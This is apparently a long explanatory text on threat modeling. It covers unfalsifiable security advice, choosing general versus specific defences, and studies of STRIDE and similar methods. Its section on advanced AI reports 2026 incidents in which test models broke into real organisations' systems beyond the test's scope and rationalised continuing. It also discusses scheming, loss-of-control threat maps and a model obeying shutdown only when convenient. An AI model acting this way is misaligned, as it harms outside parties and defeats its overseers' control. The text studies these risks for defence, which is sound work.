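Planning against uncertainty also has no obvious stopping point, because some uncertainty always remains, whereas planners who point to a particular enemy have to think again if that enemy disappears. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group critical of US military spending, called planners "uncertainty hawks" if they stopped arguing from actual threats after the Cold War and argued from uncertainty instead. The group held that this reasoning kept spending high although the threats had shrunk.

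Herley gives a more rigorous version of this complaint, about computer security:

1. A system is secure if it will avoid bad outcomes in the future. Since the future has no end date, nobody can observe that a system is secure.
2. People can observe a break-in, so they can show that a system is insecure.
3. To claim that a measure is necessary is to claim that every system without it is insecure. The only way to refute this would be to find a secure system that lacks the measure.
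4. Nobody can ever identify such a system, so no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary.
5. New attacks keep providing reasons to add measures, and nothing provides a reason to remove them. The list can only grow.
6. If the case for each measure rests on an assumption that nobody can test, there is no objective way to decide which measures matter most.

The security researcher Cormac Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. An expert who considers it insecure can always reply that the break-in hasn't happened yet, so experience can't disprove the claim. This makes it hard to rule out unnecessary advice. For example, using a different password for every account is enough to stop a leak at one website from exposing the others, but experts often treat it as necessary. Someone with 100 accounts who followed this advice with reasonably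 strong passwords would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. When researchers asked 231 security experts which advice mattered most, the answers varied widely.

Even the weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is hard to refute. If people who follow the advice do no better than those who don't, its supporters can offer several explanations, any of which could be true. The measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that it would take data on millions of people over several years to see a difference.

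Worst-case design has the same problem. A successful attack will reveal that a designer underestimated what attackers can do, but nothing will ever reveal an overestimate, such as wrongly assuming that they can steal a file of scrambled passwords. Users will then continue to put up with the extra protection.

Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, a clinic could predict that, among clinics whose staff receive at least 1,000 fake emails a year, those that train their staff will lose fewer passwords over the next two years than those that don't. If they lose as many or more, the training has failed.

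The claims studies test predictions of roughly this kind, and they produce a ranking. So the last two steps of Herley's argument go too far for common attacks, where there are enough incidents to count. A buyer only needs to know whether hardening reduces losses by more than it costs, not whether it is necessary. The argument is much more convincing for rare attacks, and for defences so widespread that no comparison group is left.

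### Whether a threat model avoids the problem

Herley rejects the idea that a threat model can justify leaving out a defence because no plausible attacker would carry out the attack. A team can check that its system meets every goal in its threat model, and a break-in would show that those goals were insufficient, but no observation can show that one of them was unnecessary. Even evidence that the goals were insufficient can take years to appear. Google released a picture-cropping tool for Android phones in 2018, and researchers didn't discover until 2023 that the cropped-out part was still in the file.

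Showing that no such attacker exists is just as hard. A bakery can't prove that no intelligence agency is interested in its router. Twenty years without any sign of a spy are consistent with one who is waiting or has gone unnoticed, so anyone who wants the bakery to buy protection can raise the possibility again.

The bakery is deciding how to spend money, though, so it doesn't need proof. Suppose 10,000 similar bakeries have gone a year without anyone tampering with a router. By the rule of 3/*n*, each bakery's chance of tampering is probably below 0.03% a year. If tampering would cost a bakery $100,000, even a perfect defence would be worth no more than about $30 a year. The bakery can refuse to pay $500 for one without claiming that the spy doesn't exist. The year without tampering is a reason to leave out a defence, which a claim about what is "necessary" could never provide. Herley accepts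 that estimating probabilities is very useful in practice if one assumes realistic limits on what attackers know, can do and can afford.

This works only if bakeries would notice the tampering and the attacks would be independent. Both are doubtful for a defence contractor whose likely enemies include governments. Its threat model ends up relying on judgment about who is interested, much as a compliance list relies on judgment about what is necessary.

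Threat modeling still has the practical advantage of recording the reason for each defence. If a company guards against activists because of one controversial customer, it knows to reconsider those defences when that customer leaves. A compliance list may not give the reason for an item, so nobody can tell when that reason no longer applies.

### How sure the defender has to be

Suppose a defender can afford one of two defences at the same price. The general one removes 50% of the expected loss whatever the adversary wants. The specific one removes 80% if the defender has guessed the goal correctly and 10% otherwise. These numbers are invented. If the defender is right with probability *p*, the specific defence removes on average

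0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*.

This is more than 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

| Confidence in the guess | Loss removed by the specific defence | Loss removed by the general defence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% | 50% |

A defender who sees three equally likely goals for an adversary can be only 33% sure of any one of them, and should choose a general defence over one aimed at a single goal. A defender facing an AI system whose goals are unknown may be even less sure of any particular goal.

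The threshold depends on the other numbers, so a defender should work it out for the defences actually on offer:

| Change to the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| The specific defence still removes 30% if the guess is wrong | 40% |
| The general defence removes 65% | 79% |
| The loss is twice as large if the guess is wrong | 73% |

The last row matters to defenders who would plan only for the most likely adversary. If the less likely one would do more damage, they need to be more certain that they aren't facing it before they ignore it.

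The adversary may also adapt to the defence. Even a defender who is certain of the adversary's goal should choose the general defence over the specific one if more than about 43% of attackers would switch to an attack that the specific defence doesn't cover.

### Combining the two

Defenders can often afford both a general and a specific defence, and they can then justify the specific one with much less confidence about the adversary's goal. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million a year, each defence costs $150,000 a year, and the defender is 40% sure of the goal. Alone, the specific defence would remove $380,000 of the expected loss and the general one $500,000, so the general one is the better first purchase. If the specific defence works equally well on the remaining $500,000, adding it would remove another 38%, or $190,000, which is more than it costs. Adding it is worthwhile whenever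 the defender is more than about 29% sure.

The specific defence will add less than that if it overlaps with the general one, so the best additions cover what the general defences miss. At the hospital, the general defences miss people like Mary, who already have permission to open the files.

General defences make most sense when attackers choose victims by how easy they are to attack, when one measure can protect many people cheaply, or when the defence will be in use for longer than any guess about the adversary will stay accurate. A software company with millions of customers meets all three conditions. Specific defences make more sense when protection is expensive and can't cover every target, as with guards for railway stations, and when the adversary is well known and slow to change.

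Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* recommends a similar mixture of the two approaches. It lists five events that surprised American planners: the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) agrees with Davis that the older planning went wrong mainly because it relied on single scenarios, and less because it considered threats.

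A clinic could start with defences that are worth having against almost any attacker: prompt updates, few exposed systems, a second login check on every account, and tested backups. If it also treats senior politicians, it has a particular reason to worry about spies and curious staff, so it could require a second person's approval before anyone opens a politician's file. It should review the basic defences when attackers change their methods, as ransomware gangs did when they moved from email to VPNs. It should also review the approval rule when its patients change, and can drop it if the politicians go elsewhere.

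## Threat modeling for advanced AI, where past incidents are few

A company that develops advanced AI has to worry about thieves and faulty equipment, as any company does, but unusually, its own product is also a potential threat. Developers consider four main sources of harm.

| Source | Example | A defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse a model | A criminal asks a chatbot for malicious software | Filters that block such requests |
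| People who steal a model | A spy copies the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model | Strict limits on access to the file |
| The model itself | A model breaks rules that its developer meant it to follow | Better training, and limits on what the model can reach |
| Accidents | An engineer leaves a test machine connected to the internet | A check of every connection before the test |

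A defence against one source of harm may do nothing about another. For example, filters run on the developer's computers, so someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters.

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concentrates on three threats: models that act against the company's intent where the stakes are high, models that automate AI research, and people who use models to make chemical or biological weapons. It lists security for the model weights as one defence against the first threat, so the same security protects against the model itself as well as thieves.

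### Defences that conflict

A measure against one AI threat can make another worse. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between harms caused by incompetence, where a system does its job badly, and harms caused by misdirected competence, where it is very good at something people don't want. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Someone worried about misinformation wants less hallucination, but someone worried that a future model will work against its developers may object to reducing it, because a more accurate picture of the world could make the model more effective against them.

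Another conflict concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A developer could train a model until this text never looks offensive or alarming. Users might be happier, but the model could keep the bad behaviour and stop writing about it. The developer would then lose a warning sign.

Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, help against several threats. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often real projects conflict. The hallucination example is also weaker than it first appears, since a developer could make a model more accurate and add separate safeguards against the other threat. But a developer who wants "safer" AI without naming a threat won't know to add those safeguards.

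### The record on misuse

Misuse is the easiest of the four sources to document. Verizon's 2026 breach report includes Anthropic's data on 793 actors it had flagged for misusing its models. On NIST's scale of evidence, misuse is therefore a "confirmed" threat for Anthropic and an "expected" one for similar developers.

Like Verizon's other counts, this one includes only what somebody noticed. If Anthropic catches half of those who misuse its models, the true number is about 1,600. If it catches one in a hundred, the number is about 79,000. The count also excludes people who use other companies' models and those who run freely available models on their own computers, where no developer can flag them. It doesn't measure how much harm the actors did or how much they could have done without AI.

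A developer can still use such records as Schechter and colleagues used the ATT&CK catalogue, to check whether its list of routes to harm includes everything the flagged actors tried.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

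The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, and discovered a fourth in August. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

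| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and viewed one person's information | Almost never considered that the owner might be an outsider |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
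| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the test gave it no way to do so, and it then attacked the outsider.

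Another case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately left internet access on during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

### What the models were trying to do

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and most had written in their reasoning that they were in one.

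In September, Anthropic revised this view and said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

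Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents may have had a similar motive. According to *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, the agents noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

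Anthropic was assessing its own product, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents separately. The models didn't conceal their attacks, but the exercise had told them to attack something, so they had little reason to. Their openness therefore doesn't show how they would behave if they expected someone to object.

The motive still matters for choosing defences. Like an employee who breaks rules to finish a job, these models apparently need clear limits and a way to report that the job is impossible. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's models found a way out of their isolated tests.

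Anthropic also says it has to change how it models such threats, because a test containing only fictional systems had seemed low-risk. An analyst who started by listing assets to protect could easily have missed the danger, since the test contained nothing worth stealing.

### What to compare a model with

To estimate how likely such behaviour is, an analyst needs a reference class, and each of the obvious candidates has problems.

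Like human insiders, AI models have permission to use the systems they might harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, add that both are hard to see inside and can be deceptive. The comparison suggests ranking models by what they can access, as Bishop and colleagues recommend for employees, and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. But AI models may differ greatly from people in speed and in how widely they could deceive.

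Rates of insider crime are also hard to apply to AI. If 1 employee in 10,000 stole data each year, a firm with 1,000 employees would have about a 10% chance of at least one theft a year. A firm running 1,000 copies of a model can't do the same calculation. The copies share weights and will tend to behave alike in the same situation, so there might be no thefts or hundreds.

Software failures are a closer match, since every copy of a program has the same bug and one correction can remove it from all of them. This comparison suggests testing the model under realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. But an ordinary program that can't reach its target usually reports an error, whereas the research model at Anthropic scanned thousands of other machines.

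The closest reference class is the recent behaviour of similar models. METR (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how deceptive it was. This resembles the distinction between careless and malicious employees. By Anthropic's account, its four incidents would score high for overreach and low for deception.

Even within this class, the rate depends almost entirely on which runs the analyst counts:

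| Runs counted | Runs with harmful or unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests in Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated test that it could solve only by breaking the rules | Not stated | About 80% |

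The highest rate is more than 50 million times the lowest. The rows cover somewhat different actions, but most of the gap comes from how often a model had both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had neither. Rates can also become outdated when a new model is released. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time in the simulated tests.

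When past incidents are few, an analyst can separately estimate how often a model will have an opportunity to cause harm and how often it will then do so. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 security tests a year, and 1 in 1,000 accidentally combines an impossible task with an open connection. If a model attacks outsiders in 30% of those cases, the developer should expect about 30 attacks a year. Checking the connections could reduce that number even if the model did not improve.

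### Mapping a threat that hasn't happened

None of the 2026 incidents involved a model secretly pursuing aims of its own. For threats like that, analysts have to work from scenarios.

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help build the next generation. If the systems doing this work had goals that their developers didn't intend, they might pass those goals on to their successors, until people could no longer control the result. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out ways this could happen, drawing on published scenarios and Apollo's own expertise.

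It assumes an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. A company uses it for AI research and development.
2. It is highly capable, although it may make mistakes and people may detect what it does.
3. It has goals that its developer didn't intend and is prepared to pursue them covertly, which researchers call scheming.

Leading developers have publicly described using AI this way, which is good evidence for the first condition. The second becomes easier to meet as models improve. Most of the disagreement is over the third. Apollo points out that a scheming system would try to hide its intentions, so a developer could use one without knowing it. This is a fair point about the limits of testing, but it doesn't show that any such system exists. Anthropic's incidents provide little support for the third condition, since the company found recklessness but no hidden aims.

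Like an attack tree, the map helps a developer find where a defence could interrupt the sequence, but it doesn't estimate how likely the sequence is. It includes only routes in which the AI system carries out the steps without human involvement, so an employee who helped a model escape would need a separate entry, as would a company that gradually stopped checking its models' work.

### Asking 272 experts

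Expert surveys are one source of probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

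For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new AI safeguards, then assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

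| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI systems with unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These chances can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap and the same event could count under several of them. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". Treating the 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would ignore this overlap and give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

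The definition of catastrophe is a larger problem. McGill and colleagues valued each death at $6 million in their study of the chemical plant. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $6 trillion, or 60 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. One expert may have been picturing an expensive series of cyberattacks and another a pandemic, in which case their percentages would refer to very different events.

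The panel may also have been more worried than most people in the field. Some experts nominated themselves, and every expert rated only risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They report that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe.

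Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths makes the gap look smaller. The tournament figures imply between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths. The survey's 17% for unintended goals would imply at least 170,000 if every catastrophe killed a million people. So even the lower probabilities describe a serious risk, if they are at all accurate. But without past cases it is very hard to tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance, a difference that would change the expected deaths tenfold.

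The experts disagreed more about unintended goals and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to the lack of base rates. The survey gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

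The survey is also of limited use for choosing defences, because the experts did not rate particular measures or their costs. They estimated how much practical safeguards would help overall, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those safeguards brief, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

### Speculation and delay

Critics consider some of these threats too speculative to guide decisions. Jha and colleagues report that prominent researchers have called fears of an AI takeover "ridiculously overblown" and "nonsense", and that some argue these fears distract from harms AI is already causing. The Korea Times article, which is more moderate, says there is no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. It attributes the 2026 break-ins to training that rewards models for narrow measures of success, and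 recommends simpler measures and more specialised systems.

Jha and colleagues reply that all these concerns involve some speculation. Predicting how a chatbot will affect society requires more guesswork than measuring its score on a test, and predicting what future models will do requires still more. They also point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must mainly find it implausible, which is a factual disagreement that evidence could change.

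The opposite view is that waiting for evidence could mean acting too late. Saeri and colleagues call for urgent action, arguing that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many of the rules for governing other risks. The 2026 incidents also show that evidence can arrive slowly. Opus 4.6 carried out its attack in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to start looking. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

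Waiting for evidence makes more sense for some threats than others. Reckless models caused limited harm in 2026, and developers could use those incidents to improve their tests before such models had access to anything more dangerous. Developers would get no such warning from a model that hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for the threats with the least evidence, which is why the two sides find it hard to agree.

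Even a rough estimate of the risk can justify a safeguard. One that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is worth buying if that chance would otherwise be above 0.2% a year. The survey's estimate of 17% over five years is about 3.7% a year, so the experts could have overestimated the risk by a factor of 18 and the safeguard would still pay for itself. A measure with the same effect that cost $5 billion a year would need a yearly chance above 10%, which is higher than the experts' estimate. If the catastrophe cost $6 trillion, that threshold would fall to about 0.17%, so the case for costly measures depends as much on how bad the catastrophe would be as on how likely it is.

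### Hazard analysis without an assumed goal

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an engineering method for finding dangers without starting from anyone's motives. It comes from industries where failures can kill people. It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to keep a system within safe limits and accidents happen when that control fails. Barrett and colleagues adapted it to AI.

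The method has four steps. Applied to Anthropic's tests, they might look like this:

| Step | In the tests |
|---|---|
| Identify the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them | An outside organisation suffers a break-in. This could happen if a model with orders to attack can reach real machines |
| Map who controls what, and what information they get back | Anthropic and its testing partner set up the network, write the instructions, read the logs and can stop a run |
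| Find control actions that would be unsafe | Nobody closes the connection, or somebody stops the run too late |
| Explain how each could happen | The two companies misunderstand each other about internet access, and nobody watches the logs live |

In the third step, analysts ask whether each control action could be missing when needed, taken when not needed, taken at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially difficult with AI because models can act much faster than the people supervising them. But Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person who checked the logs every hour would have had several chances to intervene.

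The table would be the same whether the model was reckless, confused or malicious. It also includes failures by people who were all doing their jobs as they understood them. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that harm can occur even when every AI system works exactly as its developers trained it to. An analyst can still add a hostile model as one possible cause. In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, an AI system obeys a shutdown command only when this doesn't interfere with its own goals.

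Such a table is easier to fill in after an incident than before one. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work in which STPA found causes that less structured methods can miss. They didn't compare STPA with other structured methods, and they warn that no technique can guarantee a complete list. Their analysis covers a simple arrangement in which people supervise an AI system already in use. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves and people who deliberately undermine the controls.

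They also leave open whether the method would work for an AI system far more capable than its supervisors. Barrett and colleagues say that diagramming such a system's controls could be valuable even if nobody could control it, provided the designers learned from the diagram that they shouldn't build the system. Some developers are also working on safeguards meant to work regardless of a model's goals.

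### An outside review of a developer's threat model

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intent was low. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. The other claims depend heavily on the last one, because showing that a model is unlikely to follow the known routes to harm doesn't rule out a route that nobody listed. Anthropic had already missed one such route. Before the 2026 incidents, it had never run a security test that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

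In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

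They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but made no redactions. They report that they didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

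Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because safeguards are good, it may stay low when a slightly better model arrives, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, each improvement weakens the argument that the risk is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow.

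A later review suggests that this could happen soon. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models that existed on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

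## Checking whether a threat model is any good

METR had to judge Anthropic's threat modeling largely from a written report, because none of the catastrophes it covers has happened. Threat models for ordinary computer systems are easier to check. A good one should include the real threats and few false ones, lead to better defences and reduce harm.

Researchers use recall and precision to measure how complete and accurate a threat model is. Recall is the share of the real threats that the team listed, and precision is the share of the listed threats that are real. Suppose a web shop faces 50 real threats, and a team lists 40 threats, 30 of which are real. The team's recall is 30/50, or 60%, and its precision is 30/40, or 75%. Calculating recall requires a full list of the real threats, so researchers usually test people on systems for which they already have one.

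Reduced harm is the hardest to measure because serious incidents are rare. Suppose threat modeling cuts a firm's chance of a breach from 4% a year to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need to randomly assign about 1,100 firms to use threat modeling and 1,100 not to, then follow them all for a year. The firms would also have to notice their breaches. None of the studies below did anything like this.

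### How many threats people find

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE on 57 master's students at KU Leuven in Belgium. Teams of three to five looked for threats to an online newspaper system. In the third year, the system already had some security controls.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
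| Security controls in the system | None | Logins and access rules |
| Valid threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Most of what the students wrote down was correct, but they missed about two thirds of the threats. They found 1.8 threats an hour, or 0.9 if you include the time they spent writing them up.

Teams varied widely around the averages. In the first two years, the best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time on the task did not reliably find more threats.

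The students also seemed not to notice how much they had missed. The researchers got this impression from questionnaires and conversations at the students' exams, but did not measure it directly. Teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult did tend to find more of them. If a manager asks teams whether their lists are complete, the team that missed the most may therefore give the most confident answer.

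The answer key came from Microsoft's catalogue of threats, and the researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry. A team that listed a real threat outside the catalogue would have lost marks for it. The study also did not weight the threats by importance, so it doesn't show whether the ones the students missed were mostly trivial.

There was some evidence that the work led to better defences. In the third year, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, every team neglected how users would prove who they were, although the instructions told them to cover it. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted logins, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. Some of this improvement may have come from having a second try.

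### Comparing two versions of STRIDE

STRIDE has two main variants. An analyst can go through a diagram one element at a time, or consider each interaction, such as a customer sending an order to a server. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier comparison of these variants. They randomly assigned 45 students to one variant or the other and had them apply it, mostly in pairs, to a home monitoring system.

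| | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, by element | 4.35 | 2.5 |
| Correct threats per hour, by interaction | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Precision, by element | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Precision, by interaction | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Going by element did slightly better in the original study and slightly worse in the replication. None of these differences between the variants was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning within 0.5 correct threats an hour and 5 percentage points of precision of each other, and could not show that they were. A study with 22 teams was too small to show either a difference or the lack of one, so their conclusion that the variants are not equivalent goes too far.

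The replication did not measure recall, the only measure on which the original found a significant difference. Its precision was low partly because a threat could be marked wrong for lacking a description or a stated assumption. One pair got 63 threats wrong, which considerably raised its group's average number of wrong threats.

Pairs found between zero and almost 11 correct threats an hour, so a firm would probably gain more from choosing and training its analysts well than from choosing between these variants.

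### Estimating what a team missed

A firm has no complete list of the threats to its own systems, but it can estimate how many it missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose team A finds 20 real threats and team B finds 15, and 10 threats are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's threats, so it probably found about half of all the threats, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about 5.

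Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that the teams don't influence each other. In practice, both teams will find the obvious threats, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed threats too low, so the firm should treat 5 as a minimum.

### The New York City study

The fullest evidence from a working organisation comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. The agency had relied mainly on commercial products that met city and industry guidelines. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling to 25 of the agency's staff, or 37% of its workforce, in 2017 and tracked the results.

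They used Center of Gravity, a method with military origins. Each person states the goal of their work and identifies the one asset that everything else depends on. They list what that asset does and what it needs, then ask how each need could go unmet and who or what could cause that. Finally, they write a defence plan. In the web shop, the central asset might be the database, which needs electricity, a working disk and an administrator whose password nobody else knows.

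The staff took a one-hour class, practising on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own jobs. They finished their plans in 37 minutes on average and proposed 147 measures. By their own assessment, 33% of the measures were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats the staff had identified, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

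After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they regularly used ideas from the method. The researchers could measure the effects of three of the new defences over 120 days.

| New defence | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring | Staff responded to 541 intrusion attempts | How many would have succeeded |
| A second login check on 80 accounts | It stopped attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts | Whether the agency would soon have added it anyway |
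| A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | They found three unknown flaws in a web server, which the agency fixed | Whether attackers would have found them |

The agency's lead engineer for the sensors thought that all 541 attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage. If only 1% would have, the sensors prevented about five successful attacks or outages. That could still be well worth the cost, but it is a much smaller benefit than preventing 541.

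Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no comparison group, because the agency could not run an experiment on its live defences. The staff might have proposed many of the same measures if given two hours and asked what was missing. A fairer test would teach the method to half the staff, give the other half the same time without it, and have outsiders compare the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

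The study also does not show that analysing adversaries' goals helps, because Center of Gravity assigns every threat the same motive, which is to exploit the organisation's critical vulnerabilities. One manager decided to ask whether an adversary would care about a defence before adding it, but the study did not test whether this led to better choices.

Many of the measures, such as the second login check, were standard ones that a good list of baseline defences would also have included. Stevens and colleagues reply that the agency already followed the applicable standards and still lacked these measures. This is good evidence that the exercise revealed gaps, but weaker evidence that threat modeling works better than baseline defences, because a thorough check against a better list might have revealed the same gaps.

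### Threat modeling with AI

Language models can produce a long list of threats in minutes, which makes checking the list more important. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools on programs that contain deliberate flaws for people to practise finding. ThreMoLIA uses a language model, while the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool applies STRIDE to a diagram. Both received diagrams and descriptions of the programs but not the list of flaws. For each tool, an expert then checked whether each known flaw matched at least one of the threats it had listed.

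| Program | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, best result | Microsoft tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud service | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking program | 63 | 58 | 35 |
| **Total** | 70 | 65 (93%) | 39 (56%) |

Known flaws are useful for checking a threat model because they actually exist, whereas a list written by experts depends on what the experts thought of. Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in an AI system for customer support, and the Microsoft tool missed all ten. Even among the other 53, it covered only 35, while ThreMoLIA covered 48.

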